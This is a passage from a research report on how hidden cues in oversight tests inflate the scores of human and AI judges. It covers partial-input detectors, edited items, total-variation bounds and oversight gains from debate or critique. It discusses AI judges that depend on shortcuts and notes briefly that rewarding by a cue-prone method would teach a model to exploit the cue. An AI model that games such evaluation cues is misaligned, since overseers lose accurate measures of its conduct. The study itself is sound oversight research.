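The alternative is to change the cue while keeping the correct answer the same, as in RM-Bench's style variants and the careful builder's version of the footbridge item. This requires knowing what the cue is, but it directly measures how much the cue adds to the score.

In the worked test set, editing the 400 items with a cue would separate the two overseers. The subsets below are the ones that the detector produced before the edits, and the cue-follower judges items without a cue with 70% accuracy:

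| Version of the 400 items | Cue-follower: full, easy, hard | Checker: full, easy, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82%, 87.1%, 70% | 82%, 87.1%, 70% |
| Cue removed | 70%, 70%, 70% | 82%, 87.1%, 70% |
| Cue points to the wrong answer | 42%, 30%, 70% | 82%, 87.1%, 70% |

Removing the cue eliminates the cue-follower's accuracy gap between the subsets. The checker's 17-point gap stays the same because it came from the difficulty of the items.

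A verdict's agreement with a cue proves little unless it is compared with verdicts given without the cue. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers asked a model each question ten times with a cue, such as a professor's stated opinion, and ten times without it. They counted the cue as influential only if it raised the rate of the matching answer by at least 50 percentage points. If the rate changed by 15 points or less, they counted the cue as having no influence, even though the model's answer agreed with it. They also attached each cue to a randomly chosen option, so that its influence would not depend on whether it happened to be right. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes a related precaution for pairs of responses, in which the experimenter swaps the labels so that each response appears with each label.

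These designs suit language models, which can judge the same item repeatedly without remembering it. A human overseer would recognize the footbridge report the second time, so different people should judge the two versions.

Experimenters can sometimes find the edited versions they need in existing tests. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched six collections of commonsense questions for pairs in which the correct answer to each question was a wrong option for the other. Both questions then appear with the same two answers, so a model that ignores the questions can do no better than 50%. On the resulting 820 questions, 12 language models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original collections (a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order). Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the original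 rankings do not mainly reflect skill at exploiting the options. But the rankings would also be similar if all 12 models relied on cues to a similar extent, so they are weak evidence of how much any one model does.

Reversing the correct answer can also reveal a weak judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that decided whether medical advice met a criterion written by clinicians. A classifier that saw only the criterion could predict the judge's verdict better than chance. Some criteria may simply be harder to meet, so the researchers had another model write two responses for each of 493 cases, one that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of the pairs. The researchers checked the quality of the responses, but some may not have met or violated the criterion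 as intended, since a small model wrote them. The result shows that the judge often missed a change in the correct answer, but does not establish that the criterion's wording decided the verdict.

### A cue that only some judges used

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, combined a detector with edits to test judge models, which read the log of an AI agent's failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. One collection, ALFAgent, contains 30-step logs of an agent playing text games. Its builders planted an error in each run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then let the run continue. By accident, the steps after the error contained no written reasoning, so a rule that always picks the last step with reasoning finds the error in 310 of the 311 logs.

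The cue is so strong that the hard subset has only one item, which makes the split useless. Xu and Gao therefore moved the cue by having a language model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps. The reasoning then ran to the end of the log, while the error stayed where it was.

| Judge | Accuracy before the edit | Change after the edit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | −9.0 |
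| Qwen3-8B, trained on ALFAgent labels (two runs) | 99.7–100% | −35.7 and −30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on ALFAgent labels (two runs) | 99.7–100% | −97.7 and −99.0 |

Every judge had access to the same cue, but only those trained on ALFAgent's labels depended on it. The added text might have confused any judge, so Xu and Gao also tested a word-based classifier that judges each step separately and cannot detect where the reasoning stops. It lost 9.0 points, so confusion explains less than half of the trained judges' losses. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost no more than this classifier.

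If the trained judges had simply followed the cue, they would have named the new last step. At most 8.4% of their answers moved there, and most of their other new mistakes were scattered among other steps after the error. A researcher who counted only the verdicts that followed the cue would have missed the judges' dependence on it, so researchers also need to measure the fall in accuracy.

### Removing line breaks from scientific abstracts

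A similar contrast appears in research on programs that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, call these programs detectors, but in this report they are the overseers. The partial-input detector is a simple statistical classifier that uses no specific words, only 27 surface features such as sentence length and the rates of punctuation and line breaks. It achieved a macro-F1 between 0.833 and 0.997 on ten collections of scientific texts.

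In three collections of abstracts, most of the classifier's success came from formatting. The human abstracts kept the line breaks from their source files, while most of the machine-written ones were unbroken blocks. Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalized the formatting by replacing line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces and simplifying quotation marks and dashes. The classifier's macro-F1 then fell from at least 0.951 to about 0.74 on the three collections, and by at most 0.027 on the other seven.

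These figures describe the data. To test whether the overseers used the formatting, the researchers gave machine-written texts the line breaks typical of human ones, without changing a word. For comparison, they also put the same texts in the typical machine format. One public program, trained on ChatGPT's answers, rated each text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). On the three collections of abstracts, the human line breaks lowered its average rating by 0.20 to 0.27 more than the machine formatting did. They also reversed 42% to 58% of its correct "machine" verdicts, after subtracting the reversals caused by the machine formatting. The paper's abstract gives the share of reversed verdicts as 20–27%, but those figures appear to be the change in rating. The average rating from another program, RADAR, barely changed.

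Voznyuk and Grabovoy then trained RoBERTa on each collection, with and without the original formatting. Normalizing the formatting lowered macro-F1 on new texts from the same collection by 0.074 on average across the ten collections, and by 0.225 on the three collections of abstracts with the line-break cue. The models trained on those three with the original formatting scored at least 0.995 when the cue was present, but only 0.333 on four other collections without it, which is the score for always giving the same verdict. Models trained on the normalized text could not rely on the cue and learned something more useful, averaging 0.652 on the same four collections.

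The same treatment made no difference to DeBERTa, a similar language model, which averaged 0.878 before and after. DeBERTa discards line breaks and repeated spaces before it processes a text, so it could not have used the cue. If the 27-feature classifier divided these abstracts into easy and hard subsets, any gap between DeBERTa's scores on the two would have to come from something other than the cue.

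### When the overseer misses the edit

An overseer may keep her verdict after the truth changes because she never noticed the change, not because she followed a cue. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, examined this problem in nine models that judge reasoning about images. Each item has an image, a correct piece of reasoning and a copy with one false claim about the image, for example that the tallest bar in a chart is blue.

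They computed two scores:

- The detection score is the share of items on which the judge rates the correct reasoning above the false copy, using the original image.
- The grounding score comes from editing the image so that the false claim becomes true, for example by making the tallest bar blue. It is the share of items on which the judge's verdict on that claim changes, minus the share on which the verdict changes after a harmless re-encoding of the image.

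A judge that ignores the image has a grounding score of 0, but so does one that reads the original image well and misses the edit. The detection score helps to distinguish them, because a judge without the image should not be able to beat chance on it.

Llama-3.2-Vision had a detection score of 1.00 and a grounding score of 0.00 on 22 questions about highlighted states on US maps. An auditor who saw only the grounding score would conclude that the model never uses the maps. With so few questions, the 95% interval for detection runs from 85% to 100%, so the model's verdict could still change on up to about 15% of similar edited items.

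This case has a different cause from the one the two scores were meant to expose. In a later check, Khanbayov and Kurban found that the judge's average rating fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but ratings rarely crossed the threshold between acceptance and rejection. The verdict did not change even when they replaced the map with a blank image. Because the verdict was too coarse to show the drop in ratings, researchers should record ratings or confidence levels wherever an overseer can give them.

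The larger sets provide better evidence that judges miss edits. On sets of 100 and 104 items, all nine judges scored higher on detection than on grounding. Under the researchers' assumptions, a typical judge acted on only about 54% of the edits that concerned a feature it could otherwise read. The researchers do not know why. For three of the four judges they tested, changing the height of a bar by more did not make the verdict more likely to change accordingly, as it should have if the edits were too small to notice.

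The edits can also create new cues. In an early version of the map questions, judges that saw no map still detected almost every false claim, because the false capital was usually not among the answer options. Fixing this cut the set from 48 items to 22. In the corrected set, judges without the map had detection scores from 0.36 to 0.64, depending on the model. An experimenter should therefore run the partial-input detector again on the edited items.

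### Combining the split with the edits

To rule out a missed edit, the experimenter can show each rewritten report with two versions of the answers. In one, the cue still favors the old answer. In the other, the answers match in length and style, so there is no known cue. Suppose the experimenter does this with 100 reports, and three overseers switch to the new correct answer at these rates:

| Overseer | No known cue | Cue favors the old answer |
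|---|---|---|
| Relies on the cue | 85% | 50% |
| Misses many edits | 50% | 50% |
| Checks reliably | 85% | 85% |

The first two overseers look the same when the cue is present. The first switches on 85% of the items without the cue, so she can find the changed passage, and the cue must stop her from switching on many of the items that have it. The second does no better without the cue, so the cue does not explain her failures.

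The split then provides a control for the opposite edit, which removes the cue but leaves the truth unchanged. The experimenter draws a random sample from both subsets and rewrites the answers to remove the cue. Rewriting other items just as extensively, but leaving the cue in place, shows how much rewriting alone lowers accuracy. If the overseer relied on the cue, her accuracy should fall by more than that amount on the easy items, where the cue was helping her. On the hard items it should stay about the same, or rise if the cue had been misleading her. A similar fall in both subsets would suggest that the rewriting had made the items harder to judge.

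## What does it show when a detector finds no cues?

Splitting the items requires a detector that beats chance, and in some tests none does. A researcher may run her detector on a set of two-option items, get 50% accuracy, and conclude that the set has no cues and that the overseer's accuracy needs no correction. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) draws a similar conclusion from a language model trained on the answer options of school science exams, without the questions. It takes the model's low scores as a sign that the right answer is hard to guess, but notes that the model scored slightly higher on 12th-grade exams and suggests that the longer answers there might contain more hidden patterns.

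When a detector finds no cues, the result shows that one model, trained in one way, could not guess well. In general, this rules out only the cues the detector could see and learn. It provides no evidence about cues that depend on the part of the item the researcher hid, and little about cues that are too subtle for the detector or too rare in a small test.

### Cues that need both parts of an item

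*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that a detector can fail completely. Feng and colleagues altered SNLI, the language inference test that Gururangan and colleagues had split a year earlier, so that a trivial pattern gave away every label, yet a detector that saw only the hypothesis could not find the pattern.

One dataset contains three copies of each item, each with a different label, and the name of that label replaces the copy's premise. For example, the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Contradiction" and once with "Neutral". A detector given only the hypothesis cannot score above 33%, because the same sentence appears with all three labels. A model given both the premise and the hypothesis can read the label off the premise and score 100% without understanding anything.

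A detector that saw only the premise would catch this immediately, so Feng and colleagues made another dataset that hides the label from both kinds of detector. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F). The two words together determine the label:

| Premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
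| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If a detector reads only the premise and finds A, the label could still be any of the three, and the same is true if it reads only the hypothesis and finds B. Together, the two words determine that the label is entailment. In the strictest version, these nine combinations are the whole dataset, so either detector scores 33%, while a model with the full input only has to memorize nine cells.

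An oversight test could contain a cue like this by accident. Suppose the builder of the footbridge item copies the correct answers word for word from the reports and has a language model phrase the wrong ones. An overseer could then search the report for each answer and choose the one that appears there, without working out why the city closed the bridge. A detector given only the question and the answers cannot identify which phrases come from the report, so it could score 50% on a test that an overseer can pass by text search alone.

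#### One extra word

Feng and colleagues also looked for such cues in the unaltered SNLI. They trained a classifier based on BERT, an early language model, on different amounts of each item:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 70.10% |
| Hypothesis and the last noun of the premise | 74.6% |
| Both sentences | 88.28% |

The hypothesis-only classifier got 29.9% of the items wrong, and these form the hard subset. Adding one noun raised accuracy by 4.5 points. Feng and colleagues describe this as solving 15% of the "hard" items, since 4.5 is 15% of 29.9. But the 4.5 points are a net gain. The classifier with the extra noun probably got some of the easy items wrong, in which case it solved more than 15% of the hard ones.

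In one of the newly solved items, the premise describes a boy hanging on a pole and smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is that the boy is crying. The hypothesis-only classifier predicted entailment, but with the word "camera" added, it correctly predicted contradiction. The researchers looked up the three training items that the classifier represented most similarly to this one, and all had "camera" as the last noun of the premise. In two of them, a child smiles at the camera and the hypothesis is that the child is crying. SNLI's premises are photograph captions, and people usually smile for photographs, so "camera" together with "crying" suggests a contradiction.

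The extra noun, which Feng and colleagues call an artifact because it looks useless to a human reader, is sometimes real evidence. If the last noun of the premise is "beach" and the hypothesis says people are at the beach, the noun supports entailment. Some of the 4.5 points may therefore come from a small amount of legitimate use of the premise. Even so, a classifier without the full premise solved many items that the hypothesis-only detector had sorted as hard, so the hard subset still contained shortcuts.

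Feng and colleagues give SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning, as another warning. Its builders chose wrong answer options that fooled a group of partial-input detectors and other simple classifiers, but BERT then solved the test easily from the full input. Feng and colleagues conclude that a test built this way may be just difficult enough to fool the classifiers used to build it.

### The best possible detector

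A low score does not rule out a cue, even one that lies entirely in the part the detector sees. A verdict test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers shows why. How well any detector can do depends on how different the two kinds of answer look, which is measured by the total variation distance (TV). TV is half the sum, over every possible input, of the absolute difference between the input's probability among correct answers and its probability among wrong ones. It is 0 if the two kinds look exactly alike and 1 if no input could belong to both.

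Suppose a detector can see only whether an answer is long or short, and that 80% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones are long. Then:

TV = ½ × (|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5

The best strategy is to call long answers wrong and short ones correct. This gets 80% of the wrong answers and 70% of the correct ones right, for an accuracy of 75%. The general formula is:

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

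It takes four steps to derive:

1. Let p be the probability of a given input among correct answers and q its probability among wrong ones.
2. The best detector chooses the label with the larger probability. Half the answers have each label, so this input adds half of the larger probability to the detector's accuracy.
3. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, so the input adds ¼(p + q) + ¼|p − q|.
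4. Over all inputs, the sums p + q add up to 2 and the differences |p − q| add up to 2TV. The total is ½ + ½TV.

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) states the same result as an error rate of ½ − ½TV and calls it "folklore", meaning that specialists know it but nobody in particular discovered it. The formula also applies to the choice format when the answers are in random order. The two classes are then the items with the correct answer first and those with the correct answer second.

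A real detector can match the best possible accuracy or fall short of it. If its true accuracy is d, then:

TV ≥ 2d − 1

The right-hand side equals the earlier estimate of the share of items with a cue, but here it is a lower bound on TV and holds even if cues are not decisive. Chandak and colleagues interpret their results this way. Their detector's 83% accuracy on the two-option TruthfulQA implies a TV of at least 0.66, and a better classifier might show that TV is higher.

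When d = 50%, the formula gives only TV ≥ 0, which is true of every test. A detector would score 50% on a set with no cues, but it could also score 50% by missing cues that would let a better detector score 100%.

The formula also covers only the part of the item that the detector sees. In the dataset of nine code-word combinations, TV between any two labels is 0 for the premise alone and for the hypothesis alone, but 1 for both together. Calculating TV for the full input would not help find cues, because it is 1 in any correctly labelled test that a perfect reader can solve.

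#### Looking beyond overall accuracy

*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) uses a detector's accuracy on each class to set a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the classes. The two accuracies add up to at most 1 + TV, so Youden's J, which is their sum minus 1, can't exceed TV. The paper also shows that with the usual cut-off of 0.5, an estimate can entirely miss a real difference that a different cut-off would reveal.

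In an oversight test, a detector could easily recognize a real cue and still score close to chance. Suppose a test has 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, and the phrase "potential risk" appears in 15 of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones. A detector that recognizes the phrase and guesses on everything else has an expected accuracy of 50.75%, which is indistinguishable from chance on 1,000 items. But the 15 answers it rates as most suspicious are all wrong, which would happen by chance only about once in 30,000 tries. It is therefore worth checking a detector's most confident predictions before reporting that it found nothing.

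### What a score of 50% leaves open

A detector's test score only estimates its true accuracy, d. If it gets 100 of 200 two-option items right, the 95% interval for d runs from 43.1% to 56.9%. Putting the upper end into the formula c = 2d − 1 gives 0.14, so about 14% of the items could have a decisive cue. This holds even if the detector recognizes every such cue, because it could have guessed unluckily on the other items.

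Larger tests leave less room:

| Two-option items, half of them right | Upper end of the 95% interval | Share of items that could have a decisive cue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.6% | 19% |
| 128 | 58.5% | 17% |
| 200 | 56.9% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 53.1% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 51.4% | 3% |

The row for 128 items matches the size of each task in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Cues in 14% of items would be enough to matter, because an overseer who gets those items right and 70% of the others right scores 74% overall.

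A researcher can calculate in advance how many items she needs. To have an 80% chance that a perfect detector will score significantly above 50%, at the usual 5% level, she needs about 190 items if 20% of them have a decisive cue, 780 if 10% do, and 3,100 if 5% do. Halving the share of items with a cue roughly quadruples the number needed. If only 20 of 200 items have a cue, even a perfect detector has little more than a one in four chance of scoring significantly above 50%, so the test will most likely give a nonsignificant result despite containing cues.

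Real detectors do worse, because they also have to learn the cue. With 200 items and five folds, each detector trains on 160 items, of which only about 16 would contain the cue. If a detector recognizes only a share r of the cues and guesses on the other items, its accuracy is:

d = ½ + ½rc

The upper limit on c is then (2d − 1)/r, with d set to the upper end of its interval. If a detector recognizes half of the cues and scores 50% on 200 items, up to 27% of the items could still contain cues.

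### Equal scores on a random split

A detector that has found no cues can still divide the items into two subsets, and the overseer's accuracy on them can look reassuring. In the 1,000-item set used earlier, 400 items have a decisive cue, and the overseer gets all of those and 70% of the others right. If the detector only guesses, each subset has, on average, 200 items with a cue and 300 without. The overseer then gets 200 + 210 = 410 items right, or 82%, in both the easy and the hard subset.

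A researcher might conclude from these equal scores that cues did not affect the overseer. In fact they raised her score by 12 points, and the hard subset contains as many of them as the easy one. A better detector gradually exposes the difference:

| Cues the detector recognizes | Detector's accuracy | Overseer, easy | Overseer, hard | Items with a cue in the hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 200 of 500 |
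| Half | 60% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 100 of 400 |
| Three quarters | 65% | 86.2% | 74.3% | 50 of 350 |
| All | 70% | 87.1% | 70.0% | 0 of 300 |

The hard score matches the overseer's true accuracy on items without a cue only in the last row. When the detector recognizes half of the cues, a quarter of the hard items still contain a cue. A mediocre detector will therefore inflate the hard score of an overseer who benefits from cues.

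A random split can also produce a gap by chance. The figures above are averages, and if the detector guesses, the overseer's two scores will still differ by up to about five points in 95% of splits. Researchers should therefore publish the detector's accuracy and its interval alongside those scores. If the interval includes 50%, readers can't infer much about cues from a gap or the lack of one.

### How much the choice of detector matters

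Nobody knows in advance what share of the cues a detector will recognize, but comparing detectors shows how much one can miss. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the answer options from three tests without the questions. The models were not trained on the task and saw only 5 to 25 worked examples in the prompt. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, they beat a baseline that always chooses the most common answer letter, once by 33 percentage points. In a separate comparison of three sizes of LLaMA-2, larger models did better.

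The researchers also trained T5-Large, an older and smaller model, on the options from two of the tests. On ARC, the school science test, it did no better than the baseline. The prompted models did beat the baseline there, so someone who had used only T5 might have wrongly concluded that ARC had no cues. Balepur and colleagues think that T5 mostly picks up patterns of wording, while the larger models also draw on general knowledge. On HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings to short passages and a model wrote the wrong ones, the trained T5 scored 72.1% and the prompted LLaMA-2 scored 58.5%.

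Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B as a detector, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro. The same model scored only 23% when they prompted it without training.

| Test | Chance | Trained detector | Prompted detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 25% | About chance (T5-Large) | 55.7% (GPT-5) |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 72.1% (T5-Large) | 58.5% (LLaMA-2 70B) |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% (Qwen3-4B) | 23% (Qwen3-4B) |

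The GPT-5 result comes from *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, which tested 12 newer models on 1,000 questions from each of three tests. All 12 scored well above chance without seeing the questions. Letting them reason before answering raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, and making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly. The researchers call their figures a lower bound because better prompts might raise them.

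These comparisons show that neither kind of detector can replace the other. A prompted model can apply knowledge that a small trained one lacks, but it never sees which answers in this set are correct, so it cannot learn that the builder's wrong answers tend to have brackets. Brown and colleagues make this objection to "blind" tests, in which a model answers questions about images or videos without seeing them. Such a test does not show which questions a model could answer after learning the patterns in the test.

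A detector that rates one option at a time could also miss cues that lie in how the options compare, for instance when one is an odd number and the others are even. Balepur and colleagues had models judge each option separately as true or false, then converted these judgements into a score comparable with choosing among all four. On ARC and MMLU the models did worse this way than when they saw the options together, so some of the cues must lie in comparisons between options.

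*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* (2025) is the closest of these studies to an oversight test based on a document. The researchers gave language models only the answer options from reading comprehension tests, without the passage or the question. The models consistently beat the majority baseline on five tests. Methods based on eliminating options one by one, or on imagining a passage that would fit, had similar accuracy, so the researchers suggest that the models were reasoning and not just exploiting artifacts. That might be reassuring for an ordinary reading test, but not for an oversight test, which has to measure checking.

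A strong detector can also make too many items look flawed. *BenchMarker* excludes items for which models inferred the question from the options, which reduced the apparent share of flawed items in TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. This adjustment makes less sense when the detector already has the question and the hidden part is a document.

### Repairs that remove only the known cue

Test builders often use a detector to find and remove cues, then run the same detector again. A low score the second time shows that the repair worked against that detector. One question in the *Test-Time Reasoners* study was about what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. After the researchers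 replaced the engine with a kitchen item, the model chose the glass bottle. This change removed one cue from one item, but it doesn't show that the whole test was free of cues.

GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to be cleaner. Prompted models given only the answer options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a detector on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag, so by that measure the cues were easier to detect in the subset.

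*BenchMarker* found other side effects. In GoldenSwag, fewer items had more than one correct answer (4%, down from 18%) or options of noticeably different lengths (43%, down from 52%), but more had grammatical mismatches between the question and the options (79%, up from 68%). In MMLU-Pro, which added wrong options written by a language model, more items had implausible wrong options (17%, up from 7%) or a "wrong" option that was actually correct (22%, up from 10%). For example, one question asks how much an atomic number changes, and the official answer is "zero", but one of the new wrong options is "does not change".

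The researchers used language models to find these flaws, and even the best single model agreed only moderately with human annotators on writing errors (kappa 0.53), so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, both repairs achieved their stated aims and introduced problems that their builders had not been looking for. After any repair, researchers need to train a new detector on the revised items, and they should also try kinds of detector that the repair did not use.

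### A score below chance in SEA-NLI

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) interprets a detector's failure to find cues as evidence that its test is robust. The test covers language inference about Southeast Asian cultures. In one item, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis says that he bought bedding. The correct label is contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

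GPT-5.2 wrote the items under strict rules against known cues. For example, hypotheses for the same premise could differ in length by at most four words, and a contradiction could not simply add "not". Two classifiers, one based on word counts and one on DeBERTa, then labelled the items, and GPT-5.2 rewrote any item that either classifier labelled correctly. Native speakers checked the final 2,160 items. The "normal" set has 1,443 items that passed without rewriting, and the "hard" set has 717 rewritten ones.

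To check for remaining cues, Chomphooyod and colleagues prompted two language models with the hypotheses alone. Their scores were between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The researchers concluded that the test is robust against simple artifacts and requires a model to reason about both sentences. Two simple rules that they tried on the same items make this conclusion difficult to accept. All the scores below are weighted F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the three labels, weighted by how often each label occurs. They refer to the English versions of the items:

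| Method | What it sees | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, prompted | Hypothesis | 20.9% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B, prompted | Hypothesis | 21.0% | 24.5% |
| Longest is entailment, shortest is neutral | Hypothesis length | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Most shared words is entailment, fewest is neutral | Both sentences | 54.1% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, prompted | Both sentences | 86.8% | 76.5% |

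The length rule needs only the hypotheses, and it scored far higher than the language models that read those hypotheses in full, so the models evidently missed a cue. The researchers attribute the rule's 54.0% on the hard set to the large share of entailments. This may explain much of it, since always answering "entailment" would also score well on such a set. But the rule also beat 33.3% on the normal set, where the three labels are equally common. Ranking three hypotheses that share a premise may have helped somewhat there, because it exploits the fact that each has a different label.

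The word-overlap rule uses a cue of the kind that Feng and colleagues described. Counting shared words requires seeing both sentences, so no hypothesis-only detector could have found this cue. Filtering lowered the rule's score only slightly, from 56.9% on the unfiltered items to 54.1% on the normal set, which is still about 21 points above random guessing.

The scores below chance may also come from models defaulting to "neutral". A model given a hypothesis without a premise has no reason to call it true or false, so "neutral" is the natural answer. A model that answered "neutral" 90% of the time and split its other answers evenly, regardless of the correct label, would be right on 33% of the normal set. Its weighted F1 would be about 22%, close to what the two models scored. Their low scores could therefore reflect this default, in which case they would not be evidence about the hypotheses.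 In the paper's own error analysis, Gemma-SEA-LION's most common mistake was a wrong "neutral", even when it was given both sentences. Reporting how often the models gave each label would show whether they defaulted to "neutral" here.

The filtering could also have lowered the scores, as it did for the search program on the ARC Challenge Set. In both cases the builders kept only items that two systems had got wrong.

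Chomphooyod and colleagues have other evidence that the test requires cultural knowledge. When they gave two models a summary of the relevant topic along with the culture's name, scores rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Their claim that they found no pattern a model could use as a shortcut is harder to defend, given the results of their own length and overlap rules.

### How to make a null result informative

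A researcher who finds no cues should be able to say which cues she would have found, and she can say this better if she uses several kinds of detector. She can train a word-based classifier and a language model on the items, using out-of-fold predictions, and also prompt the strongest model she can get. None of these would detect a cue that depends on the hidden document, so she should add a few crude rules that use the document but don't require understanding it. One rule could choose the answer that shares more words with the document, and another could choose the answer with the longest phrase copied from it. If such a rule beats chance, an overseer could do the same.

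Human readers can help too, but they need practice. Like the stranger in the footbridge example, they should first study several dozen pairs of answers with the correct ones marked, then try new pairs. Their advantage is that they can often say what they noticed, so the builder knows what to fix.

#### Planting a cue

A positive control tests whether the detector can find a cue that the researcher knows is there. She plants the cue in a copy of the test and runs the same detector with the same settings:

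1. Choose a random 10% of the items and add an unnecessary detail in brackets to each wrong answer.
2. Train the detector again, with the same folds and the same amount of data.
3. Record its out-of-fold accuracy on the altered items.
4. Repeat with cues in 5% and 20% of the items to find the smallest share that it detects reliably.

If the detector misses the planted cue, its failure to find cues in the original items tells us little about whether they contain any. Similarly, when judges kept their verdicts after researchers edited an image, some had missed the edit. *Test-Time Reasoners* also planted cues, such as duplicate options, but to check whether the models' written reasoning would mention them, and it did.

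The planted cues should resemble the ones that the builder's method is likely to produce. A detector that catches an obvious cue, such as brackets, may still miss a slight difference in tone. A useful set includes one cue in the wording of the answers, one that depends on the question, and one that depends on the document, such as a phrase copied from it. A detector without the document should fail on the last cue. If it succeeds, the planting has introduced some other cue.

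#### Stating an upper bound

The positive control also provides an estimate of r, the share of cues that the detector recognizes, which makes it possible to calculate an upper bound on the number of cues that remain. Suppose the detector scores 51% on 1,000 original items and gets 80 of the 100 altered items right:

1. The 95% interval for its accuracy on the original items has an upper end of 54.1%.
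2. If the detector recognized every cue, up to 2 × 0.541 − 1 = 8.2% of items could have one.
3. Its accuracy on the altered items is 80%, so r = 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60.
4. Dividing 8.2% by 0.60 gives an upper bound of about 14%.

The estimate of r is uncertain because it comes from only 100 items. The lower end of its 95% interval is 0.42, which raises the bound to 19%. The researcher can then report that decisive cues as easy to detect as the planted brackets could remain in up to about 19% of the items. This is less impressive than reporting that the detector found nothing, but a reader can use it to calculate how much the remaining cues could affect an overseer's score. If an overseer scores 82% and 19% of the items could have a decisive cue, her accuracy on the other items could be as low as 78%.

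## How do the subsets change the verdict on an oversight method?

Most oversight experiments compare methods rather than overseers. Their main result is the oversight gain, the rise in overseer accuracy when she has the help of a method such as debate or critique. Suppose a new overseer judges the worked test set of 1,000 items, in which 400 have a decisive cue. She has too little time to check every report properly. Alone, she is right on 75% of the items with a cue and 60% of the others, or 66% overall. A researcher then tries two methods, and each raises her score to 76%:

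| | Items with a cue (400) | Items without a cue (600) | Full test | Easy subset (700) | Hard subset (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 75% | 60% | 66% | 68.6% | 60% |
| With method A | 100% | 60% | 76% | 82.9% | 60% |
| With method B | 85% | 70% | 76% | 78.6% | 70% |

In the footbridge item, a critic using method A might point out that nobody asked for a bolt count in brackets, while a critic using method B might direct the overseer to page 41. Both remarks lead her to the right answer, but only method B would still help if the builder had written the wrong answer more carefully.

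The full scores are tied, and on the easy subset method A looks better. On the hard subset it adds nothing, while method B adds 10 points. The full gain is a weighted mean, like the full score:

full gain = (easy share × easy gain) + (hard share × hard gain)

Method A's overall gain is 0.7 × 14.3 + 0.3 × 0 = 10 points. A developer who rewarded a model according to method A's verdicts would teach it to leave out the brackets, and the gain would then disappear.

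### When a cue cancels out of the gain

Cues don't affect a method's gain if they add the same number of points with and without the method. Alone, the overseer scores 15 points higher on items with a cue than on items without one. If the two kinds of item are otherwise equally difficult, the cues add 0.4 × 15 = 6 points to her full score. With method B the difference is still 15 points, so the 6 points cancel when her full score alone is subtracted from her full score with B. With method A the difference grows to 40 points and the cues add 16 points, 10 more than when she works alone, which accounts for the whole gain.

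Equal inflation is a special case, though. An overseer may instead work out the answer when she can and fall back on the cue when she can't. Suppose she works out a share s of the answers, and the cue is right with probability q on the items that have one:

- accuracy on items with a cue = s + (1 − s)q
- accuracy on items without a cue = s + (1 − s)/2

If a method raises s by 0.2, the overseer gains 10 points on items without a cue. On items with a cue she gains 0.2 × (1 − q), which is 5 points if q is 0.75 and nothing if q is 1. Cues can therefore hide a real improvement. If an overseer is already right on all 400 items with a cue, and a method raises her accuracy on the others from 60% to 70%, she gains only 6 points on the full test and 4.3 on the easy subset, but the full 10 on the hard subset.

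Any other reason for a high starting score has the same effect. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the researchers replaced a judge with a larger model from the same family and kept the debates unchanged. Scores are macro-F1, which balances the two labels, on programming problems:

| Judge | Sees the answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
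| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |

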